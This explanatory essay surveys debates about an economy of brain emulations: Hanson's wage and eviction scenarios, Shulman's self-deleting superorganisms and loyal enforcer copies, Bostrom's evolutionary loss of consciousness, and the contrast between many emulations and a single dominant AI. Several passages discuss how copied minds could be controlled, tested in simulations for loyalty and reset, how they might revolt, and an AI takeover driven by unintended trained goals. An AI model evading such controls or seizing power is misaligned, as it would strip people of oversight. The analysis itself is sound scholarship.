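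Risk also builds up in calendar time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance every year that a war, a new government or a failed data centre wipes out the retired. The lawyer's chance of completing even one subjective year is then 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. On average she would last 100 calendar years and experience six months, which is still more than the 37 days she would get by spending the money at once. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, she would experience only 18 days on average. With a constant risk, living slowly on investments gives her more life only if the yearly return is higher than the yearly chance of losing everything.

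Hanson acknowledges that instability in the wider civilisation limits how long slow retirees can expect to live. He estimates that the era of emulations might last only a year or two, which a retiree running at 1/200 speed would experience as two to four days.

Slowing an emulation down also saves money only up to a point. *Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that very slow emulations still have to store a complete mental state. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an emulation's speed halves the cost of computing but leaves the cost of memory unchanged, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory costs more than computing. Hanson used rough figures for the brain's memory and computing to estimate that the slowest sensible speed is between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.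 An emulation that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year, and Grace remarks that immortality at such speeds looks a lot like dying.

Even at 1/200 speed, a retiree can't defend her interests. If the owner of her hardware gave her 30 days' notice, she would experience about three and a half hours in which to read it, find a lawyer and move. She would need someone faster to act for her, most likely her clan. Hanson observes in the 2012 talk that we don't kill today's retirees and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. He was explaining why biological humans might be safe among emulations, but the same incentive could also protect slow emulations if most workers expected to join them. Workers who expected to be deleted instead would have less reason to protect retirees.

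### Whether the Alices would go quietly

Shulman doubts that millions of Alices would wait for Google to switch them off. They would know what was coming and be close to one another, and many other emulations with the same prospects might help them. He expects them to use politics or violence to take money from the owners of capital, unless those owners can reliably make them obey. This would threaten the comfortable future that Hanson predicts for biological humans, who would live on that capital.

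Hanson replied the next day in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* (Hanson 2008), arguing that ordinary people in poor cultures have accepted mass slavery, the starvation of the poor and the killing of old people who could no longer work. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," he writes, adding that people in rich societies can afford "luxurious attitudes". He is predicting how emulations would come to feel.

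The history is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. A society can last for centuries while its poor starve, even if they don't accept it, as long as they are too weak or scattered to resist. The Alices, by contrast, would be skilled programmers inside the computers that somebody wanted to clear. At least the early generations would also remember growing up in a rich society, and would presumably bring its attitudes with them. Selection might eventually change those attitudes, but the first large evictions could come before then.

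Hanson also considers ways to prevent revolts that don't depend on acceptance alone. Owners might have to promise a minimum standard of retirement, perhaps endless life in a cheap, slow virtual world, before emulations would agree to borrow a body. He thinks cultures that could avoid such promises without frequent revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. Owners in those cultures could fit bodies with devices that track and disable them, as some lenders do with cars. They could introduce better versions gradually and spread copies that would become obsolete together across different sites, so that the losers had no common time or place to rebel. They could also choose emulations with no history of revolt, including in simulated tests, or arrange for other copies of the same person to own the hardware and "pull the plug".

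One of Hanson's precautions would also reduce the number of evictions. If a clan trained its members in several trades, a new programming language would ruin only some of them, and the clan would survive. The rest might help them, but Hanson proposes the arrangement to prevent revolts and doesn't say that they would. Shulman accepted that methods like these could work, but objected that a society able to evict whole lineages peacefully must have very powerful means of controlling its members, and that someone would be tempted to use them for more than collecting rent.

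## Shulman's superorganisms: copies that accept deletion

The Alices would resist eviction because each wanted to go on living. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is about emulations who would accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, as worker bees die defending a hive. He argues that such groups would get much more work out of the same hardware than emulations who put their own survival first, and that they could easily become the majority in an unregulated market.

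### What a group gains from deletion

Hanson's short-lived copies are cheap because nobody pays for their rest. Shulman adds that a group could choose the best moment to copy, since distraction and boredom, like tiredness, affect people's work. An emulation could save its state regularly and find out which saved state it works best from, and the group would start every short task from that state. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background. The group would then save that copy's state and start more copies from it to do parts of the job.

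Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Suppose the lawyer from the earlier examples drafts 50 per cent faster in her best hour than in an average one. On the same hardware, copies that lived only through that hour would draft three times as much as a permanent lawyer who works 12 hours a day. Output would double because the copies never rest, and rise by another half because they are always at their best.

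That gain comes only once, whereas improvements in training can build on each other. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them, use the best to build the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive.

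Suppose, for illustration, that different teaching methods made the copies' output vary with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of 1,000 copies would on average be about 6.5 per cent better than the mean, and ten equally successful rounds of selection would raise output by almost 90 per cent. Real gains would be smaller, because the top score would be partly luck and the easiest improvements come first. If luck affected the scores as much as teaching did, ten rounds would add about 57 per cent.

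Running 1,000 copies through a month-long course would cost about $830,000, at $10,000 per copy per year. If the failed copies insisted on living and were too damaged to work, they would cost another $10 million every year. Shulman therefore considers deletion essential to such experiments. Archiving the failures would save nearly as much, since storage is cheap, so members would only have to accept that they may never run again.

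Rivals could adopt any teaching method that worked on everyone, but methods that depended on the quirks of one mind would help only that lineage. Shulman expects a group's lead to grow with the number of these lineage-specific methods it finds.

Finally, a group could keep its members loyal. It would save an emulation whose loyalties it knew, check copies with psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software. Each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change its values. Hanson relies on contracts to stop copies from undercutting their clan, but loyal copies wouldn't want to undercut it. A group that had paid for an expensive improvement could therefore limit the number of improved copies and keep their wages above cost, without relying on courts to punish piracy.

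### Outbidding emulations who want to live

Shulman argues that near subsistence even a modest advantage in productivity would let a new lineage take the hardware that others need. Suppose a superorganism produces g times as much as an ordinary emulation on the same machine. Its members want nothing for themselves, and in a competitive market it adds copies until their earnings only just cover their running cost. Clients pay the same price for the same work whoever does it, so the ordinary emulation earns

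ordinary emulation's pay = running cost ÷ g

With a running cost of $10,000 a year, this gives the following figures.

| Superorganism's output per machine | Ordinary emulation's pay | Yearly shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% higher | $9,524 | $476 |
| 30% higher | $7,692 | $2,308 |
| Three times as high | $3,333 | $6,667 |

In the earlier example of the older lawyer, a rival who still wanted $12,000 a year needed an advantage of more than 20 per cent to ruin her. A superorganism that asks for nothing above its running cost can ruin her with any advantage, though a small one would take longer to use up her savings. Higher rents wouldn't save her, because she would pay them too.

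Shulman's argument applies to emulations who depend on wages. If the lawyer owned her computer, she would pay only the $5,000 for energy and cooling, so until the machine wore out she could live on $7,692 a year, but not on $3,333.

A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman doubts that the ban would survive competition between countries. If two economies started at the same size and one doubled every five weeks while the other doubled every four, the faster one would be about six times as large after a year. The slower country might repeal its ban to keep up, or the faster country might grow strong enough to disarm the slower one. He allows that a ban could last under a world authority able to control the competition.

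Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by individuals who care about their own survival. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For the individuals, attacking means a 90 per cent chance of death, so the threat deters them. A superorganism would regard such losses as no worse than everyday deletion, and could replace them as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. If it fell from 100 million members to 10 million and could double every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

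Archive copies weaken the contrast between the two powers. An individual with a recent archive copy stored safely might also survive the retaliation and lose only a few minutes of memory, if somebody paid to restart her. Retaliation might therefore deter all emulations less than it deters biological humans. An opponent could still deter a superorganism by threatening its archives, its chip factories or whatever it exists to protect, rather than its members.

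### Permanent tyranny or enforceable treaties

A government that could make any number of loyal copies could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with them. Shulman suggests there might be one such copy for each of the other residents. After a short period of work, the government would replace each copy with a fresh one made from the same saved state, so its officials would never drift from its ideology. A dictator with such a staff would no longer depend on people who might tire of orders or change sides. Such officials could instead enforce a ban on dangerous weapons or a liberal democratic constitution. In Shulman's view, the technology makes it easier to create a singleton, and the result could be an appalling and permanent totalitarian state.

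It could also make treaties between rivals enforceable. Suppose two rival countries, each governed by copies from a different lineage, want to ban a weapon. Each will sign only if it can inspect the other, but doesn't want foreign spies in its own laboratories. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams made up of copies from both lineages. A team would run inside an open-source program that protected it from tampering, and every member could check the information coming in from outside and independently warn the world of a violation. Messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide a code in them. The countries would also regularly return the inspectors to a saved state, so they couldn't take home what they had learned about the host's defences.

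If enough lineages joined, these teams could monitor the whole world and end the competition that Shulman fears. Without a treaty, a group might have to accept changes to its members' minds that could drive them insane or alter what they cared about, because refusing could leave it below subsistence if a rival accepted them. Competing space colonists might also burn almost all the resources they reached just to spread faster.

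The inspectors would still have to trust their hardware. Publishing the program's code wouldn't help if the host country controlled the chips and fed the inspectors false pictures of an empty weapons factory. Hanson's loyalty tests depend on emulations being unable to tell a good simulation from reality. Both sides would need to build or examine the machines and guard them. Regular resets would also make gradual violations harder to see, because an inspector who forgets each day's visit can't notice a factory slowly growing unless the team keeps detailed records. Those records could contain the secrets the resets are meant to protect.

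Whether the world got a tyranny or a workable treaty would depend largely on whose copies enforced the rules. Shulman therefore recommends choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, before competition has time to change their values.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in an October 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that emulations with shared values can coordinate better, but doubts that the gains would cover the cost of keeping their values the same. In nature and in human organisations, loyalty is stronger in small units than in large ones, and a team shares more values than a nation does. Members who adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could be expensive. Even if copying made this cheaper, he would expect groups somewhat larger than today's, not a single worldwide one.

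Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from deletion. Farmers who couldn't live off their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, though none belonged to a superorganism. Before making a copy, emulations could agree to the terms of its life, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay for it. They would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, so applying the same rules among their own copies would take little extra effort.

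He also expects groups that rely on one template to innovate less. Copies assigned to different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge their minds afterwards. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Making people still more loyal might also reduce their mental agility somewhat, because evolution has already fitted them for loyal teams.

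A superorganism could avoid part of the specialisation problem by keeping a separate template for each trade. Hanson himself expects that all the workers in some ranges of jobs would be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that these copies would find it easier to agree with each other. He and Shulman disagree mostly about whether that agreement could extend much further.

For ordinary paid work, Hanson's argument about contracts seems strong. A lawyer's copy could agree in advance to work for an hour and then end, and a sealed computer with a time limit could enforce the agreement. This could provide most of the gain from starting at the lawyer's peak. Loyalty would then save only the cost of guards and lawsuits. Near subsistence, even that saving might decide who can afford hardware, as the 5 per cent row of the table illustrates. Loyalty would matter more in war and between governments,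 where there may be no court to enforce a contract.

Some readers of the exchange objected to its premise, because they expected other kinds of intelligent machine to arrive before emulations. Shulman replied that he thought emulation probably wouldn't come first. He had explored what would follow if it did, and thought some of his conclusions applied more widely. His 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, had already applied the argument to copyable intelligent software in general. Human emulation still looks distant. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the first models of fruit fly or fish larva brains could arrive within years, but scaling the technology up to mice and humans would take an enormous investment.

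### Drift and shared flaws

Deleting a copy after a day keeps her loyal, but it also erases what she learned. She can leave notes for the next copy, but reading them takes time. If each day's work added one minute of essential reading, after a year the next copy would spend half of her 12-hour shift catching up, and after two years all of it. The notes could also spread disloyalty, since a copy who came to resent the arrangement could write down her reasons or a plan.

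Good summaries would postpone the problem, but eventually the group would have to let a trusted copy live longer, learn more and become the new template. Her values could change as she learned, and the group would depend on its tests to catch the change. Suppose the group updates its template after every week of experience, and each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a change in values that the tests miss. The chance of at least one such change in 1,000 updates is 63 per cent. At 1,000 times human speed, those updates would take one calendar week.

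A tyranny could avoid this risk by never updating its police, but the police would then understand society less and less unless the tyranny also stopped it from changing. Shulman's permanent totalitarian state is therefore most plausible where the rulers are willing to give up most progress and have no rival who could overtake them.

Uniformity is also dangerous because every copy shares the template's flaws. If one person in a hundred takes bribes, a police force of a million different people includes about 10,000 corrupt officers, and the others can catch them. A force of a million copies of one person has a 1 per cent chance of being entirely corrupt and a 99 per cent chance of having no corrupt officers. An enemy who stole one copy could use her to find out which arguments and tricks worked, then try them on the others. Resets would help the enemy, because an officer who forgets each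 day can't recognise a trick tried on her yesterday. Joint inspection teams are safer in this respect because their members come from different lineages and probably have different weaknesses.

### Whether people would consent

As with low wages, a few willing people would be enough. Shulman thinks they might accept deletion for different reasons. Some, following Parfit, would think that what matters survives in the remaining copies. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it for a cause. He suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments.

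He adds that even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them care about one another. If she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, she won't want either to put itself first. She might therefore agree to training that made her copies less selfish, though the training might not work, and a copy who remained selfish might no longer accept the bargain after the split.

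Copies of one person won't necessarily sacrifice themselves for the group. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that emulations who all believed the individual is paramount would gain little from sharing that value. To be self-sacrificing, they would have to value the group's orders above their own lives, though they could disagree about nearly everything else.

Consent is least reliable in the experiments Shulman expects to be most valuable. A healthy emulation might agree to let the group alter her copies' brains and delete the failures. But the alteration could change the values that led her to agree, and a copy who wakes up confused or mentally ill may want very much to live. The group would then have to delete the copy by force or pay to keep her running.

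## Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios: when human minds themselves become uncompetitive

A superorganism would still consist of whole human minds. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what would happen if competition also changed the minds themselves. He describes two possible futures, without predicting either, in which society grows richer and more complex while everything people value disappears from it. He wants to weaken the belief that evolution, having produced consciousness, language and science, will keep leading somewhere good.

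Past progress is weaker evidence for that belief than it seems. Suppose life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, before anyone there could think about the question. People on the remaining planets would look back on a long run of progress, as we do. Even if progress has been nearly inevitable so far, the conditions behind it could change, and cheap copying of minds would be a very large change. Hanson had already suggested in 1994 that such copying might make the evolution of human values a powerful force again.

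### Minds that hire out their thinking

Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers" begins with emulations who make many copies of themselves. Researchers gradually learn to separate an emulated mind into modules, such as those for arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners.

An emulation can rent skills instead of keeping them. She drops her own arithmetic and hires a module to do her accounts, then hires another to put her thoughts into words. Eventually she pays an executive module to read her goals and manage her life. Emulations who prefer to do this thinking themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, cost more for the same work, so those who outsource replace them over time.

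The survivors might be single modules, vast colonies of modules, or something as complex as a human mind but built very differently. Bostrom worries that none of them would be conscious. They would then be like companies, which most people think matter only because of the people in them. An economy made up entirely of unconscious systems could be cleverer and richer than ours without benefiting anyone. Bostrom doesn't object to minds that run on silicon, provided they are conscious.

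This scenario requires that human minds can be split into modules that are useful outside the mind they developed in. Bostrom concedes that this might not be possible. A mathematics module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case the most efficient unit might stay about as large as a human mind. The modules must also be able to work without consciousness, and there is no accepted theory of consciousness that could settle whether they can.

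### Work and nothing else

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may stay conscious but lose humour, love, games, art and friendship. Bostrom imagines them working without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom reaches this point by asking why people enjoy such things now. Our ancestors' tastes helped them survive and have children in their world. That world has gone, but the tastes remain because biological evolution is slow. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly any men do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires no longer match what would leave the most descendants.

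Emulations could lose this protection quickly, because a copy takes moments to make and has the same desires as the original. Suppose the members of one clan spend one hour of a 12-hour working day writing poetry, which doesn't help their other work. They must charge about 9 per cent more than an otherwise identical clan that never writes any. The clan without poets wins more contracts, pays for more copies and makes up more of the next generation, so poetry can disappear even if nobody dislikes it.

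Art might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and a witty poem may tell others something similar about its author. Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve much that we value. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which emulations don't need in order to reproduce. Inspectors might also check a mind's abilities directly, making displays unnecessary. And some displays have little value in themselves, as when chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

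Scott Alexander applies the worry to the whole economy. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. Each change raises profits, and at the end no human wants anything from the business. Alexander calls this the "Ascended Economy", an idea he associates with the writer Nick Land.

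Alexander places Hanson's emulations partway along this path, since they have already lost their biological bodies and the ordinary way of having children. In a passage Hanson quotes in his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander expects employers to give workers simulated stimulants and to remove their sexual desire almost at once. He sees almost no interesting difference between such workers and machines, and isn't sure what it would mean for them to be conscious.

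Hanson answers that Alexander underrates how useful human behaviour is. He argues that breaks raise output even when workers are well motivated, and that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only the task in front of them, he says, often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long and frequent essays on top of a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist, is just the sort of person an emulation economy would copy. Hanson therefore expects competition to repair and reuse human habits before it discards them, though he offers no assurances about the long term.

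This is a good reason to expect the first emulations to have recognisable lives. It helps less with Bostrom's question, because friendship and daydreaming would last only as long as they were economically useful. Hanson describes, for example, short-lived copies that end before they need a break.

### How an emulation economy could end itself

A worker whose trade changes may lose her job to a better-trained copy. Whole human minds could likewise be replaced if something cheaper could do their work. An emulation economy would be well equipped to find such a replacement, because researchers could read the state of every simulated cell and test changes on copies, as Shulman's superorganisms would.

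Developers would also have a strong financial motive to edit emulations. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* considers an edited emulation that does the same work with 10 per cent less processing power and pays 5 per cent of its wages to the people who developed the edit. In the lawyer example, the edit would cut running costs from $10,000 to $9,000 a year. If wages stayed at $12,000, the lawyer would pay a $600 fee and still be $400 better off. If all 69 million lawyers used the edit, its developers would collect about $41 billion a year. The commenter expects many people to do such research, and each success would make unedited minds less competitive.

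A larger saving would come from running only part of a brain. Suppose checking leases for errors needs only a fifth of the lawyer's brain, so a partial mind could do it for $2,000 a year. Competition would push the price of a year's checking towards $2,000, and a whole lawyer who costs $10,000 a year could compete only by checking five times as many leases. She might keep work that needs her whole brain, such as calming an angry client, until researchers found a cheaper way to do that too.

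Purpose-built software would not have to start from a human brain. It could use what emulation research had taught people about thinking and leave out everything else. The economy could therefore keep growing while this software replaced emulations, and emulations could fund and carry out the research that put them out of work.

In online discussions of Hanson's scenario, some people doubt that a vast population of emulations would form even temporarily. They argue that many processors can simulate different parts of one brain at the same time, so extra hardware can make one mind faster instead of adding more minds. One brilliant person running at 1,000 times human speed wouldn't need to explain the problem to anyone else, whereas 1,000 people at ordinary speed would each have to learn the background and then coordinate. These few fast minds would soon give themselves better working memories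 or more neurons. After that, nobody would want to duplicate the basic machinery of a human mind trillions of times, because a small number of improved minds could do more with the same hardware.

Using one fast emulation instead of many copies saves less background learning than it seems to, because an emulation can study before it is copied. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of study and 1,000 hours of work. One fast emulation uses 1,100 hours. If 1,000 emulations each study separately and then do one hour of work, they use 101,000 hours in total, but if one emulation studies first and then makes the copies, the total is again 1,100. The fast emulation keeps an advantage only where the parts of the project depend closely on one another.

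Extra processors can also speed up one brain only so far, because each part has to wait for signals from the others, and running individual chips faster costs disproportionately more. Some participants in these discussions raised both problems. Hanson assumes that cost stays proportional to speed over a wide range. If so, one very fast mind costs about as much as many slow ones, and the choice depends on the task. The prediction that a few minds would replace trillions therefore depends mostly on improving those minds, which requires someone to redesign a human brain successfully.

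### Why brains might resist redesign

Hanson thinks that would be very hard. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange, Hanson (2016) compares the brain to old financial software that survives only as object code, the form a machine runs, without the notes and structure that would help a person understand it. Someone could copy the program perfectly and still be unable to turn it into a clean general-purpose version.

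Rafal Smigrodzki objected to Hanson that brains are modular and organise themselves from a few principles. He cited devices that read signals from a few hundred electrodes in the brain and move a limb, bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. He argued that if crude equipment can replace whole regions, engineers with access to every cell should be able to do much more. Hanson replied that one such result doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that programmers have had only limited success in rejuvenating old systems.

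Hanson gives the argument in more detail in his blog post *Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?*. Large animals consist of many small cells, which is wasteful because each cell keeps its own outer barrier, sensors and means to make almost everything it needs. Evolution has still kept this arrangement for about half a billion years, because the parts of a cell fit together so well that a better large design would require starting almost from scratch. Hanson thinks brains may be similar. They mix memory with processing and learning with doing, and each part helps with many tasks, so future minds might reuse human brains with modest changes, as bodies reuse cells.

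He concedes that an emulation must devote an entire brain to even the simplest task, which is why people automate simple tasks first. He expects human-like minds to last longest in work that is closely tied to other human work, such as law, marketing, planning and management. On this view, the hypothetical lawyer would be among the last to be replaced.

A commenter on the post questioned the comparison with cells. Evolution had already done an enormous amount of work by the time multicellular animals appeared, and repeating it would have taken almost as long again. Human economies grow much faster. The commenter expected the next hundred years to involve more economic work than all earlier history, so repeating old design work might soon be feasible.

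Hanson's own growth estimates strengthen this objection. If output has been doubling every 15 years and starts to double every month, the new economy produces more than all earlier human history in about eight months. Economic output is only a rough measure of the effort available for redesigning brains, and a bigger research budget doesn't guarantee a discovery. Still, an entangled design that is too expensive to replace in the first month might be affordable to replace by the twelfth. Hanson says only that he is trying to see into the early part of the era. His argument supports a delay but gives little reason to expect human-like minds to remain competitive for long afterwards.

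### Whether anyone would give up consciousness

Some readers of Bostrom doubt that a society would let consciousness disappear. If a single edit removed it, and people could tell which minds still had it, few would choose that edit for themselves, because the person meant to benefit would no longer be there. Someone might still make unconscious copies of herself to do her work. While she controlled them, they would be machines she owned. They would become dangerous if they could hold property, spread without her permission or take what belonged to others.

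People might also have no way of telling which minds were conscious. Nobody would then know that anything had been lost, and those who cared about consciousness in the abstract might forget about it whenever it got in the way of other goals. This could still be a loss, even if nobody noticed it and the minds that had stopped being conscious could not object. Some sceptics, however, take people's readiness to forget about consciousness as a sign that it matters less to them than they claim.

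A gradual loss is harder to resist. An emulation might happily give up a millionth of what she values about her own mind if that doubled how much she had of the rest, and she might do the same the next day. No single trade would be worth resisting, but after enough of them little of the original person would remain. People already make a similar trade when they let satellite navigation replace their sense of direction.

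An emulation might be much cheaper than a biological human, but one edited emulation would probably be only slightly cheaper than another. Such small steps leave more time to react, and emulations running at high speed could notice an unwelcome kind of mind and act while it was still rare.

The loss of fun may also be less likely than Bostrom fears. Designers might be able to make minds that enjoy their work, and the capacity for enjoyment might use very few resources. Once every available resource was in use, there would be less to gain from more work. But even a tiny disadvantage can matter over many rounds of copying, and workers with hostile neighbours might never be able to relax.

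A laboratory experiment in the 1960s showed how competition can strip out whatever doesn't help with copying. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus into a dish containing everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh dishes. The strands no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat, and after 74 rounds they had lost more than four-fifths of their length. *Technology will destroy human nature*, an essay by Kaj Sotala, compares these strands with minds that shed whatever technology has made unnecessary. The comparison illustrates selection well, but minds, unlike the strands, might foresee what was happening to them and agree to stop it.

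### Could anything short of a singleton stop it?

Foresight would help only if people could act on it together. Bostrom considers two ways to do so: preventing minds that lack the valued qualities from arising, and changing which minds prosper.

An emulation can check that a copy is exact before running it, but this would not stop minds from evolving, because they also change as they learn, acquire new abilities or combine with other minds' modules. Bostrom suggests that an emulation might appoint a copy of herself to judge each change and reverse it if necessary. That would help only people who wanted to stay as they were, and some people alive today would gladly outsource their thinking or give up leisure to have more copies. Stopping everyone from making such choices might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

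Bostrom therefore prefers to change the economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep what he calls "eudaemonic" qualities, meaning consciousness and an interest in things worth doing for their own sake. Unconscious workers could still be useful, as other species are to us, so long as they didn't crowd out the eudaemonic minds.

A single country would struggle to keep this policy because rivals without it would grow faster, which is also why Shulman doubts a ban on superorganisms would last. The selection that the policy suppressed among minds would then recur among countries. Bostrom concludes that if the bad outcome is the default, only a singleton could prevent it, because a singleton has no rivals.

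The case for urgency depends on how fast selection works. Suppose leaner minds start as 1 per cent of the population, and their number relative to ordinary emulations grows by a fraction s each month. After t months,

leaner minds per ordinary emulation = (1 ÷ 99) × (1 + s)^t

| Monthly gain on ordinary emulations | Time to reach half the population | Time to reach 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 years | 77 years |
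| 10% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100% | 7 months | 13 months |

Hanson expects the whole era of emulations to last only a year or two, so small advantages might have little effect before something else ended it. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience even four years as 4,000, which is plenty of time to negotiate a treaty. But a small cost advantage can produce a large monthly gain, because emulations who live on wages near subsistence can lose their hardware to a rival who is only slightly cheaper. Selection would be reliably slow only among emulations with reserves.

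Wealth could protect emulations and biological humans by freeing them from the need to compete for wages. An owner who spent 1 per cent of her wealth on pleasure every month would, after ten years, have about 30 per cent of what she would have had if she had reinvested everything. In a growing economy, she could still be far richer than when she started. Bostrom accepts that conscious, fun-loving minds might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world shrank. He would still call this a disaster, because minds without those qualities would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly that such lives continue could reasonably disagree.

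Survival on these terms requires secure property, and Bostrom doubts that markets alone would provide it. More productive minds might rob the owners openly or influence governments to change the law. The owners' own values could drift over long periods. Each owner might also want conscious minds to survive but leave others to pay for it. Property rights don't yet cover the resources of space, which the most efficient colonisers would probably reach first.

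Commenters on *Superintelligence 18* tried to design a protection that needed no singleton. One proposed treating each clan as a single citizen with a vote, a basic income and responsibility for supporting its own copies, so that a clan that multiplied recklessly would impoverish only itself. Others replied that less efficient clans would still have to defend their share against more efficient ones. The proposer assumed that a monopoly of force would keep order between clans, and a critic pointed out that this leads back to a singleton.

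Bostrom describes one route that doesn't start with a central authority. If minds could commit permanently and verifiably to an alliance, some conscious ones might negotiate a place on the winning side of a war and be safe afterwards. He considers this a wasteful and risky detour, and the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

His conclusion is therefore less restrictive than it sounds, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, and even a widely shared moral code that includes its own means of enforcement. Any arrangement that protected property everywhere and permanently would probably qualify too. Slow selection could give people more time and wealth could keep some valued minds alive, but making either protection permanent would take worldwide coordination of some kind. Sotala expects all such efforts to fail. Bostrom is less pessimistic,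 but he warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should try to build one now.

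## Many emulations or a single AI: what differs and which could come first

Bostrom's singleton could be a government or an alliance, but most fears of an AI takeover concern a single machine. That future differs from Hanson's emulation economy in two ways, which people often treat as one. Hanson's workers are copies of human minds, while engineers would have designed or trained the machine. Power in Hanson's economy is also shared among many agents rather than held by one. Either difference can exist without the other, so there are four cases.

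| | Many agents, none in control | One agent in control |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated minds | Many emulations: Hanson's competing clans, firms and cities | One dominant clan: copies of a single person run the world |
| Designed minds | Many AIs: systems from rival developers trade, compete and perhaps fight | One AI: a single system outgrows everyone else |

Who decides how the world develops depends mainly on whether a single clan or AI dominates. With many emulations or many AIs, the world's development results from trade, lawsuits, elections and wars, and nobody chooses its overall course. If one clan dominated, decisions would reflect one person's character, or the judgement of whoever chose the saved state that the clan copies. If one AI dominated, decisions would reflect whatever goals its training had produced, which might not be the ones its developers intended.

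Some concentration of power is likely even with many emulations. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations than among people today, because a ruler could run faster than her subjects and put short-lived copies of herself in posts that require trust. He also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many cities and firms.

Poverty caused by competition also belongs in the left-hand column. Hanson's lawyer earns little because another clan would do her work for less, and AIs that had to pay for their own hardware would face the same pressure. A dominant clan or AI has no rivals, so it can choose how many copies to run and how well they live. It might still create trillions and spend only the bare minimum to run them, but nothing would force it to. Biological humans could lose their wages in all four cases, since each includes cheap substitutes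 for their labour.

Emulations and AIs get their values in different ways. Developers have to instil values in an AI through training and then find out whether they succeeded. An emulation starts with everything the scanned person cared about, without anyone having to write it down, but only if the model of the brain is accurate enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that common antidepressants alter how people process emotion and that a change to one building block of one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble the original person on a drug that never wears off. The post also expresses doubt that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

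Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article about a disputed fruit fly emulation, argued over how much inaccuracy a mind could tolerate. One reader pointed out that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or add noise, and expected brains to be at least as robust. Another replied that only random errors tend to cancel out. A tiny dose of LSD changes a person's whole experience because it pushes many synapses in the same direction. A modelling mistake that affected every neuron of one type would also be a systematic error.

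Many agents can correct local mistakes. If one clan's training makes its members reckless, other clans can stop hiring them. Many agents are much worse at correcting a mistake that everybody profits from, such as the gradual loss of leisure that Bostrom fears. A single ruler could stop that loss at once, but nobody could correct the ruler's mistakes. If the ruler were a dominant clan, it would at least remember being a biological human. That is some reassurance, although many human tyrants have harmed people they understood well.

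### Would emulations and AIs differ in practice?

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Caplan objects that Hanson "greatly overstates" the difference between an emulation scenario and one with general AI. He expects employers to copy only the most docile people, in which case an emulated worker would behave much as customers want an AI to.

A reader commenting on the review saw a tension in Caplan's position. People who expect emulations to become mindless workers usually think intelligence is a simple core that engineers could separate from emotions and opinions. If so, someone could presumably put that core on a computer and improve it rapidly, which makes a takeover by one AI more likely. Yet the reader recalled that Caplan had sided with Hanson against that possibility. The objection applies to anyone who expects emulations to lose their human traits through redesign, but it doesn't quite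 refute Caplan, since an employer can choose an obedient person without knowing how to edit a brain.

Employers might well notice little difference between emulations and an AI, but other people would have reasons to care. A company can retrain an AI for a new task or replace it with a different design, whereas an emulation's abilities stay close to those of the person scanned. An emulation also has a childhood, relatives and perhaps memories of voting, which could win her political support that an AI would lack.

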